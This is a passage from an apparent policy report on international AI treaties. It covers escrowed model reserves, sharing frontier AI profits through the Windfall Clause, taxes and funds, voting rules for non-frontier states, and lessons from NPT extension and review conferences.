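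A nuclear power station refuels every year or two, so a government usually has time to find another supplier, whereas an AI company can close an account immediately. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A country that used a foreign model in its hospitals and tax offices could face much greater disruption, and the supplier's government could threaten to cut off access during an unrelated dispute.

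An AI reserve could work somewhat like the fuel bank. An international agency would keep enough computing power in several countries to run essential public services for, say, a year. Unlike uranium, chips and models go out of date, so the agency would have to replace them regularly. It would also need working connections to each country's systems before an emergency, since moving a hospital to an unfamiliar model could take months.

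Developers would supply this reserve by placing the weights of the model versions that public services used in escrow with the agency. If a supplier cut a country off without proof of a breach, the agency would run the model for that country. It would not hand over the weights, so the country could keep using the model but not modify it. Developers would still worry about theft. They might be more willing to deposit an older model, which a hospital would probably prefer to none.

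Using several suppliers is cheaper, and governments can start now by writing contracts that let them change models, keep their own data and store a published model as a backup. This approach works less well for chips, because American export rules also cover many chips made abroad. American export packages could make switching suppliers even harder if they tied a country's chips, models and security tools to the same group of companies. The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues propose would give smaller countries another supplier, but if it bought all its models from American companies, its customers would still depend on the American government.

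A treaty could also limit the reasons for cutting off a country's access to AI. The agency checking compliance, rather than the supplier's government, would decide whether the country had broken its promise. If the agency found that it had, essential services would continue for six months. The supplier could still block an individual user who tried to design a weapon.

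## Sharing the profits of frontier AI

Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries may value cash more than goods or services of the same price, because cash can pay for teachers or repairs to the electricity grid, while computing power can only be used for computing. A state that gave up frontier AI could therefore ask for a share of what the technology earns. The NPT offers little precedent for this, because no article obliges the nuclear powers to pay other members. The best-known plan for sharing AI's profits puts the duty on companies instead of governments.

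### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those became enormous. OpenAI was one of their funders. The payment depends on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the economy grows. The rates are marginal, as with income tax. In their illustration, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

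If G is world output and x is the company's profit as a share of it, the payment is:

- nothing, if x is 0.001 or less
- 0.01(x − 0.001)G, if x is between 0.001 and 0.01
- [0.00009 + 0.2(x − 0.01)]G, if x is between 0.01 and 0.1
- [0.01809 + 0.5(x − 0.1)]G, if x is above 0.1

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives the following payments.

| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Share of profit paid | Payment per person worldwide |
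|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | 0.4% | 10 cents |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% | $1.30 |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10.5% | $30 |

A company would owe very little until its profits passed 1% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned that much.

Even the first threshold, about $120 billion in profit, is well above the revenue of the specialist AI developers. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. In August, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year. The companies also spend much of this revenue on computing power. Even if OpenAI kept half of its $70 billion as profit, it would have less than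 a third of the profit at which the clause first requires payment.

By contrast, Google's parent company, Alphabet, would already owe a few hundred million dollars a year if it had signed, because the clause counts all of a company's profits. Alphabet earned about $132 billion after tax in 2025, mostly from advertising.

### A promise that costs more each year

Directors of US companies must act in the company's interest, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this need not stop them from promising to give away billions, because courts judge such a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Chinese company law requires firms to bear social responsibilities, but O'Keefe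 and colleagues, who are not specialists in it, regard that duty as unenforceable.

The expected cost of promising to share these profits looked small in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world output would be $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. They estimated the cost of the promise at about $650 million, 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. They reduced the value by 10% for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 per year, gives about $1.1 billion.

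The promise would now cost a leading developer far more. If the company saw a 5% chance of earning $2.4 trillion a year from 2036 onwards, the cost would be about $53 billion today at the same 10% rate. Directors would find it hard to present that as ordinary corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company would be less willing to sign once it had a clear prospect of such profits. The clause therefore tends to attract the companies least likely to have to pay.

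### Taxes, shares and free computing

A tax would not depend on a company's willingness to sign. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, concedes that taxation might be better overall. Its main objection is that governments spend most tax revenue at home, while a private contract can send money anywhere. A leading state could tax AI profits and raise its foreign aid budget, but according to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

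In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that countries where a very large company has customers should be able to tax a quarter of its profit above a 10% margin. Under that rule, if a developer had $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit, its customers' countries could tax $5 billion of the profit. The same developer would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. But the plan needed a treaty that has never come into force, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no effect in the United States. The plan would also have done little for the poorest countries, which buy few digital services.

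A global fund could instead own shares in AI companies. Dennis and colleagues describe a public body that buys stakes and distributes the dividends across countries. The fund would gain most when AI companies did, which is also when workers might lose most. Buying stakes is expensive, however. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 valued the company at about $500 billion, so $3 billion would have bought 0.6% of it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that developers could grant shares or convertible bonds instead of paying cash. The shares they propose would carry no vote, so recipients would share in the profits but have no influence over development.

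Developers could also share their profits by providing free computing, an idea Sam Altman has called "universal basic compute". This would cost a company less than it charges customers, and officials could not easily divert it to private bank accounts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue more generally that technology can help people without some of the conditions and distortions of aid money. But the supplier could still cut recipients off, as it could with other forms of remote access.

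### The UN's proposed fund

In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to give every region a minimum capacity to use AI. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the UN secretary-general, makes the case for it. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. According to the report, which sorts countries into five tiers, expected returns in the lowest two are often too low to attract enough private investment, so the money would have to come from domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid.

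The UN Secretary-General's financing options for AI capacity building are all voluntary. They include bonds that raise money now against future donor pledges, debt forgiveness for countries that invest in AI capacity, and grants that depend on results, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of the yearly revenue of a single technology company (UN Geneva, 2026). That is true of Alphabet or Amazon, but $3 billion is about 4% of OpenAI's reported revenue. Contributions are voluntary, so no government or company owes any part of the target. At 2025 prices, the full amount would buy about 97,000 H100 chips, without buildings or electricity. By then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company,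 had installed about 200,000 Nvidia chips at one site in Memphis.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting an initiative in five countries that aims to mobilise $1 billion, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). Development banks generally use "mobilise" to cover loans and private investment as well as grants.

The United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI in Africa in November 2025. A year later just over 10% of it was being deployed, an official said in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The Abu Dhabi Exports Office handles the money and can lend to governments that buy from Emirati companies. African countries may get useful data centres this way, but they must repay the loans, and part of the money returns to the UAE as sales. A treaty that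 counted export credit as benefit sharing would let the leading states meet their obligation by promoting their own industries.

### What developers have promised since 2025

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at a hundred times their money for the first round, and anything above the caps was to go to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and abolished the caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It can receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

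Whether this is a better deal for the public depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. If total payouts to shareholders are T and the capped claims add up to C, the charity would have received T − C under the old structure, or nothing if T was below C. With a 26% stake, it receives 0.26T. The new arrangement is better for the charity in ordinary outcomes, where T is below about 1.35C. Above that, including at the extreme profits the Windfall Clause was written for, the charity does worse unless the extra shares make up the difference.

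The foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for health research and protection against the risks of AI. People everywhere could benefit from a new medicine, but no foreign government has a right to any of the money or a say in how the foundation spends it.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and Dennis and colleagues note that this does not oblige it to give away profits above any level. Its founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, but the pledges are personal and the founders choose the recipients.

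The public wealth funds that developers have discussed are mostly national. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI among ideas for governments to consider. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Norway's oil fund, the usual template, was worth more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, and it exists for present and future Norwegians. An American version would do nothing for people in Kenya or Indonesia, even though, as *Democratising AI* (2023) argues, the value of AI models comes partly from centuries of human work in their training data.

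### Promises that rich countries kept and broke

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that a treaty can make rich countries pay for poorer countries' restraint. China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra cost of giving up the chemicals, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. Rich members contribute according to the scale of UN dues, and developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that approves the spending. Members set the budget for 2024 to 2026 at $965 million. The protocol acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this money. Those countries have since given up almost all of the original chemicals, helped by substitutes that industry developed.

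Climate finance has a worse record. In 2009 rich countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year by 2020, but did not agree how much each would pay. By the OECD's count, they provided about $83 billion in 2020 and first met the target in 2022. More than half of the money was in loans. The United States pledged $6 billion to the Green Climate Fund, paid $2 billion and cancelled the rest in 2025.

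Donors can also cut voluntary funding after countries have come to rely on it. Dennis and colleagues suggest the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as one inspiration for an AI fund. International funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, the largest drop in almost two decades, according to The Standard's *HIV funding squeeze deepens as US commits $887m to DRC Ebola response*. At the end of the year, $17.6 billion was available to poorer countries, about a fifth less than they will need annually by 2030. The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World’s Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) calls the 2025 cuts in health funding unprecedented in scale and speed.

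An AI fund would be more credible if, like the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund, it assigned each payer a share and gave recipients half the votes on spending. The ozone fund was also cheap, and its costs were easy to define. If the United States and China had to pay hundreds of billions of dollars, both would have much more reason to stop paying.

### How a company could avoid paying

The International Growth Centre (2025) found that when commodity prices rise, mining and oil groups book part of the extra profit through affiliates in tax havens. An AI developer could shift profits more easily, since it can assign the rights to a model to a foreign subsidiary without moving any equipment.

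O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group, so a company could not avoid paying by moving profits between subsidiaries. A company must allow for its debts before it pays dividends, so it could not legally pay the money to shareholders first. If the company sold the technology to another company not bound by the clause, the sale price would count as profit.

A developer could still keep its profit low by spending its revenue on new data centres. Its best researchers could also leave and start a company that had made no promise to share profits. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, its profit caps did not apply to their new company. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on a company's stock market value, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders, though a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. A charge on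 revenue would be simpler. At 1%, it would raise $700 million a year from $70 billion of sales, whereas the clause would raise nothing.

The hardest case is a company that refuses to pay. Any company that owed a large sum under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that it might find loopholes, outspend its opponents in court or bribe officials. They suggest making the company pay the other side's legal fees and giving recipients access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. A treaty would make payment easier to enforce, because governments could make it a condition of a developer's licence. Applying the condition to every developer would also stop investors from moving to companies that had not signed the clause. However, foreign recipients would then depend on American or Chinese regulators to collect the money.

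### Who would receive the money

Union Minière, a Belgian company, made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government money for social welfare, but the governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Governments today might accept a share of AI profits and spend it on police or palaces. Donors could reduce this risk by releasing money in stages as auditors confirm results, but that would mean more outside control.

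Cash could instead go directly to individuals. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a proposed body that would hold the money for all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If the $251 billion in the earlier example went only to them, each would receive about $300 a year, a large gain for most of them.

Paying the money directly to people would give governments less reason to join a treaty. A government that accepted limits on AI would get no revenue for its budget, and its citizens could be entitled to the payments even if it hadn't signed. A treaty could split the money between the poorest people everywhere and the governments of its members.

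### Whether money buys restraint

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 technical report, examines whether sharing profits would make developers more careful. It models companies competing to build transformative AI, each of which can go faster by neglecting safety. A company that must give away part of the profits has less to gain from winning. In a wide range of cases, the modelled companies benefit from agreeing to share profits, and they agree more often when the race is more dangerous.

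The effect would be modest at the illustrative rates. If neglecting safety raised a company's chance of a $2.4 trillion prize by five percentage points, the increase would be worth $120 billion without the clause and about $107 billion with it. A government racing for military advantage would not change course over a difference of that size.

For non-frontier states, the timing is the greater problem. They would stop developing frontier AI when they signed, but the clause would pay them only if a developer later made enormous profits. The compute caps in Miotti's treaty or the MIRI draft would make that less likely, because developers could not train the models that might earn such profits. If the leading states kept building while everyone else stopped, their companies would face fewer competitors and might owe much more, but the other states would be less secure.

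Money works better when it covers costs that a state can document. A fund like the ozone fund could pay for a national AI regulator, a register of chips and inspections, and could compensate a country that turned away a data centre meant to evade the cap. These sums would be small enough for the leading states to pay from the first year, whatever their companies earned. Countries such as South Korea or France, which could build strong AI industries, would want far more.

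## Votes for other states over frontier development

A fund could repay a country for the cost of inspections, but it would give that country no say in what the leading states build. Some governments would care more about having a say than about the money.

A treaty could give other states anything from early warning to the power to block a model. With a right to be informed, Australia, for example, would hear from Washington that an American developer had trained a risky new model. With a right to be consulted, it could object before the release, and Washington would have to answer but could still go ahead. With a vote on standards, it would help decide general rules, such as which tests every developer must run. With a right to block, it could stop a particular model, though usually only together with other countries. The leading states would give up control only under the last two, and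 how much would depend on how the treaty counted votes.

### Four ways of counting votes

Under the IAEA statute, the outgoing Board of Governors chooses the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced country in any world region that the ten leave out. These countries currently hold 13 of the board's 35 seats. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions, so the elected members could outvote the advanced ones.

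In practice, the advanced countries still keep their seats on the IAEA's board permanently. *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the board, reports that an American delegate in the late 1960s counted "11 de facto permanent members". In 1956 India's delegate had warned that domination by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. Later changes favoured the stronger countries. Members agreed in 1984 to add a reserved seat, which made room for China, and the change took effect in 1990. In 1999 they approved a larger board of 43, but too few governments have ratified the change for it to take effect.

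Intelsat, the satellite consortium, gave members votes in proportion to their investment, which followed their use of the network. Under its first rules, a major decision that was not unanimous needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. After 60 days, some decisions, including budgets and launches, needed only another 8.5%, which the United States could get without any European support (Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026)). Votes based on investment suit a safety treaty less well than a business that members pay for, because a country that invested nothing in frontier AI could still suffer from an accident.

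The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer began with a similar idea. Its members could tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if the states in favour accounted for at least half of consumption. In 1990 they replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. A tighter limit binds all members, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. Members have never had to use the vote, because they have always reached consensus. Governments could lower a compute cap in the same way.

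The UN Security Council's voting rules protect its five permanent members most. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The five therefore need at least four elected members to pass anything, but the elected members cannot bind any of the five against its will. Forethought notes that the powerful countries insisted on the veto and the small ones on the high threshold.

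### Sixty members, three leading states

Suppose an AI treaty has 60 members, three of them leading states. If each member has one vote and decisions need a two-thirds majority, 40 votes are enough to pass one. The other 57 members could supply all 40, and the three leaders would need 18 allies to block the decision.

If the 40 votes must include at least two of the three leaders, as the Montreal rule requires in practice, the other members can no longer impose a decision on all three, although two leaders and 38 other members could still outvote the third. Also requiring a majority of the 57 other members would change nothing, because any 40 votes must include at least 37 of them.

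If votes followed computing power, and the three leading states had 50%, 30% and 10% of it, the two largest would together have 80% of the votes and could pass anything on their own. The 57 members outside the top three would share 10%.

| Rule | Can the 57 outvote all three leaders? | Can the leaders decide alone? | Can one leader block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 votes of 60 | Yes | No, they need 37 others | No |
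| 40 votes, including two leaders | No | No, they need 37 others | No, but two can |
| Two-thirds of votes weighted by compute | No | Yes | The largest can |
| 40 votes, with a veto for each leader | No | No, they need 37 others | Yes |

The United States and China are currently the only leading states, so the Montreal rule, which requires a majority of leading states, would give each of them a veto. Weighting votes by compute might leave even China without much influence. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, enough to reach a two-thirds majority alone.

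The effect of each rule also depends on what happens if a vote fails. If developers may release a model unless 40 of 60 members vote to forbid it, the high threshold protects the leading states. If developers instead need 40 votes for approval, 21 refusals are enough to stop a model, which gives other states much more power. The leading states would have good reasons to resist an approval rule, because a group of 21 could refuse a safe model to win trade concessions, and every voting government would expect to see confidential details of the model.

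### What other states could decide in 2026

No international body in 2026 could stop an American or Chinese developer from training or releasing a model.

| Body | Who takes part | What a non-frontier state can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Receive findings and comment |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China but not the United States | Vote on the organisation's decisions |
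| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | Negotiate a declaration and decide whether to sign |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Withhold agreement from a joint text |

The UN General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's members serve as individuals and summarise evidence without recommending policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, but the result did not constrain it, since the panel cannot require anything of American developers. Governments held the first Dialogue in July, and in September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that neither body can lead to binding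 rules. Together they give other countries a right to be informed and, loosely, to be consulted.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has formal votes. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and others soon followed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Most are from Asia and Africa. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu 2026) reports that China ratified the agreement in November, when its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

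WAICO's Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could outvote China. On paper, this gives other states more say than the IAEA board does, because every member has a seat and no seats are reserved.

Members can do little with these votes, however. The organisation's agreement covers only civilian AI, and its tasks include training, matching suppliers with buyers, and coordinating rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks the Council might adopt legally binding principles, but none of the functions he lists would let the organisation inspect a developer or stop a model. He also warns that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two members would be enough for a meeting, so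 China and one or two early joiners could adopt the financial rules and the rules of procedure before most founders had a vote. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, questions whether members will shape the standards or adopt China's.

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produce declarations that governments are free to ignore. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. The host decides whom to invite, so a country can also lose its place.

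### Britain's offer to broker common principles

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would use the role to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). He offered Britain as an honest broker and named the G20's small working groups from the 2008 financial crisis as his model. Those groups agreed on principles that each country then applied at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026).

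On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 compact on AI. Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul* lists his four principles: people should keep control of AI and be able to intervene when it fails, developers should be open about its risks, independent experts should check how developers manage them, and countries should find ways to use its benefits. He admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

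The G20 has the advantage of including both leading states. It has no charter and takes no votes, so any text would need the agreement of Washington and Beijing, and neither would have to carry it out. The 2008 financial crisis is an encouraging precedent because it led to the Financial Stability Board, whose members still review one another's rules although its charter creates no legal duties. But by then governments had seen their own banks fail and all wanted the crisis to end, whereas each leading AI state may still hope to win the race.

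Britain could be a useful broker because its AI Security Institute has unusual access. Gopal and Manjunath write that it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model in April 2026. But such close ties may worry Beijing, especially since Burnham announced an AI alliance with the United States during his UN visit. Most developing countries would also be absent. The African Union has one G20 seat for its 55 member states, and even a full member's seat is insecure. In November 2025 President Trump said that South Africa would not be invited to the G20 meetings the United States was to host in 2026.

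### Coalitions and chambers

Gopal and Manjunath also say that their proposed mediators should draft a common text that bans fully autonomous weapons that choose their own targets, requires tests before release, and sets ceilings on AI systems that improve themselves. The ceilings would take effect when systems reach a measured level of capability, rather than on a set date. Inspection would begin with an incident hotline and grow from the existing national safety institutes. They argue that India should first build an institute that can test frontier models itself, because a country that cannot do so has to trust the developer's account of the results.

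Finland and Norway led the 22 countries whose September declaration called for an international AI body. The declaration also says that AI must stay under human control, and it proposes that the body warn governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Governments would have a right to be informed, but the declaration gives them no vote on what happens next.

A coalition would have more influence inside a treaty with formal votes. In the example above, any 21 members who voted together could block a decision that needed 40. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, makes such blocs permanent. Its Council has separate chambers for large consumers of the minerals, large investors in mining, exporters and developing countries, and a majority in any chamber can stop a decision. An AI treaty could have chambers for leading states,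 suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment, other large economies and developing countries. This would give a lasting vote to the Netherlands and South Korea, which already have bargaining power, and to Kenya and Bangladesh, which have none.

Developing countries have good reason to insist on a guaranteed number of seats. In 1961 the IAEA's members approved two more board seats, largely to make room for Africa and the Middle East, but at the same conference they again failed to elect an African country. Mayhew recounts that Britain then proposed letting two African states join the board without voting rights. Ghana and Tunisia accepted, although some governors called it "second-class membership". By 1977 Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15% of the board seats. When the United States suggested that technical advancement and financial support should also count in allocating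 seats, Bangladesh replied that the Americans had found "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution".

Two organisations in Forethought's review avoid this problem by balancing power between groups of states instead of individual states. Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines, gives developing countries and donors five board seats each. The World Bank's investment insurance agency adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. An AI body using either formula would not have to decide which African country was the most advanced.

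### Legitimacy and the threat to leave

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at WAICO's launch that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The practical argument for this is that an AI treaty needs other states' cooperation for years, and governments are less likely to enforce rules they had no part in making. Research that Forethought summarises links weighted voting to lower compliance and unanimity to higher compliance.

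Equal votes have a legitimacy problem of their own. Forty of the 60 members in the example could be small countries with a minor share of the world's population, and some of their governments might never have faced a free election. The Council of the European Union accounts for size by requiring most decisions to be backed by 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A similar rule would give more influence to India and Indonesia, but also to China.

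The opposing argument is that leading states leave bodies that outvote them, or make sure the votes do not matter. General Assembly resolutions are mostly non-binding because the powerful countries expected to be outvoted. In 1982 the United States suspended participation in the IAEA for several months after a majority rejected Israel's credentials. When some members of GATT, the world trade agreement, resisted new commitments, the major economies planned to withdraw and start the World Trade Organization in 1995, and the others had to follow or lose their market access.

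The closest warning for an AI treaty comes from the International Seabed Authority, which the United States never joined. Forethought's explanation, that the country could not get weighted votes, is too simple, because the Clinton administration signed a revised agreement in 1994 that guaranteed it a seat on the Authority's Council, and the Senate never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, outside the Authority. The United States could likewise leave an AI body and keep building frontier AI, and its developers would still have most of the world's AI chips.

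A leading state's threat to leave the treaty is weaker when losing a vote would do it little harm. The United States might accept a vote equal to other states' on how many hours a developer has to report a break-in, since leaving would hurt it more than complying, but it would almost certainly not accept an equal vote on whether OpenAI may train its next model.

A middle option is to give other states a vote only on lifting limits that the leading states have already accepted. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could agree to lift the training ban without asking anyone else. If lifting it also required 40 votes out of 60, they would have to persuade 38 other members. Those members still could not impose limits that the United States and China had rejected, so the two countries would find this rule easier to accept than a general right to outvote them.

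## Review conferences, expiry dates and exit as means of pressure

States that cannot outvote a leading state can still hold it to account at regular meetings, refuse to renew the treaty, or threaten to leave. The NPT allows all three. Article VIII allows a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working. Article X required a single conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty would last, and lets any member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Non-nuclear states have used these clauses to obtain many promises since 1970, but fairly little disarmament.

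### The extension of 1995

The superpowers wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but some of their allies, including Italy, did not want to commit themselves permanently. Under the compromise, a majority of members would decide at a conference 25 years after entry into force whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not vote to end it immediately (Selezneva, 2025).

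The conference opened in New York in April 1995. According to the Acronym Institute, a British group that follows disarmament talks, many non-nuclear governments were reluctant to extend the treaty indefinitely because they saw the five-yearly reviews and a periodic decision on extension as their only leverage over the nuclear powers. Indonesia and thirteen other states proposed rolling periods of 25 years. Canada proposed indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later (UN 1995). That made 111 of the treaty's 178 members, and 90 votes were enough to pass the proposal.

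Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that the majority for extending the NPT indefinitely resulted largely from American pressure, and that most states had wanted to tie extension to progress on disarmament. South Africa, for example, explored support for a rolling extension before it adopted the American position. They also ask why Washington resisted a firmer promise to disarm if it thought the treaty was good for everyone. But the Acronym Institute found that most governments wanted a stable, long-lasting treaty. A government could well have preferred permanence to uncertainty and still resented how little it got in return.

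Supporters of indefinite extension had the votes, but many feared that a divided vote would damage the treaty's authority, which gave the other states bargaining power. South Africa proposed a statement of principles and stronger reviews, and 174 states accepted these together with indefinite extension, without a vote. To win over the Arab states, the conference also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

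At the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, the five nuclear-weapon states promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. Members also set a 1996 deadline for a complete test ban and called for an early ban on producing bomb material. Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, describe the conference's decisions as linked but not conditional on each other. The treaty's indefinite extension would therefore stand even if the nuclear powers broke their promises.

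Of the disarmament promises that accompanied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension in May 1995, the one with a deadline fared best. Diplomats finished the test ban treaty in September 1996, although China tested a weapon four days after the extension and France resumed testing in September 1995. Governments have never seriously negotiated the promised ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, which had no deadline.

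### What later reviews obtained

In 2000 the members agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. The steps included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals, and the preservation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States left that treaty two years later. At the 2005 review, the Bush administration resisted being judged by the thirteen steps, and the conference closed without substantive agreement (Johnson (2005), in *Politics and Protection*).

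Members did better in 2010, when they adopted an action plan by consensus. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, count 22 disarmament actions in it. The plan also called for a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012, which was never held. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a new proposal for that conference, so the commitment that won Arab support in 1995 was still unmet twenty years later. Russia blocked the 2022 document because it mentioned the Russian occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

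The 2026 review ended on 22 May without agreement, the first time that three in a row had failed. A dispute over a sentence on Iran prevented agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that reviews should not focus on regional issues, because these caused all three failures.

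If regional disputes had been kept out, the conference would probably have agreed on a document, though not a strong one. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed on much else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. According to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the draft lost its call for a successor to New START, its criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The United States tried to delete a passage supporting the test ban treaty, but other members saved it.

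An early draft also required each nuclear power to report on its progress in every review cycle and discuss the report with the other members. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, later text required only one report in the next cycle, at a "private plenary", and did not mention interactive discussion. The United States then proposed adopting the section on stronger reviews separately, but Russia and China refused. The Netherlands and others had suggested holding the next review in 2030, but it will take place in 2031.

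The nuclear powers lost little when the review conference ended without an agreed document. Russia's foreign ministry did not consider this a tragedy (RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026)), and the American delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Every member's legal duties continued as before, which protects the treaty but also means that a nuclear power can prefer no agreement to a demanding one.

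### The courts and the ban treaty

Some countries have also turned to the International Court of Justice. It gave its stricter reading of Article VI in 1996, after the UN General Assembly asked it whether nuclear weapons were lawful. The judges agreed unanimously that disarmament talks must reach a conclusion, but they set no deadline, and their advisory opinion was not binding.

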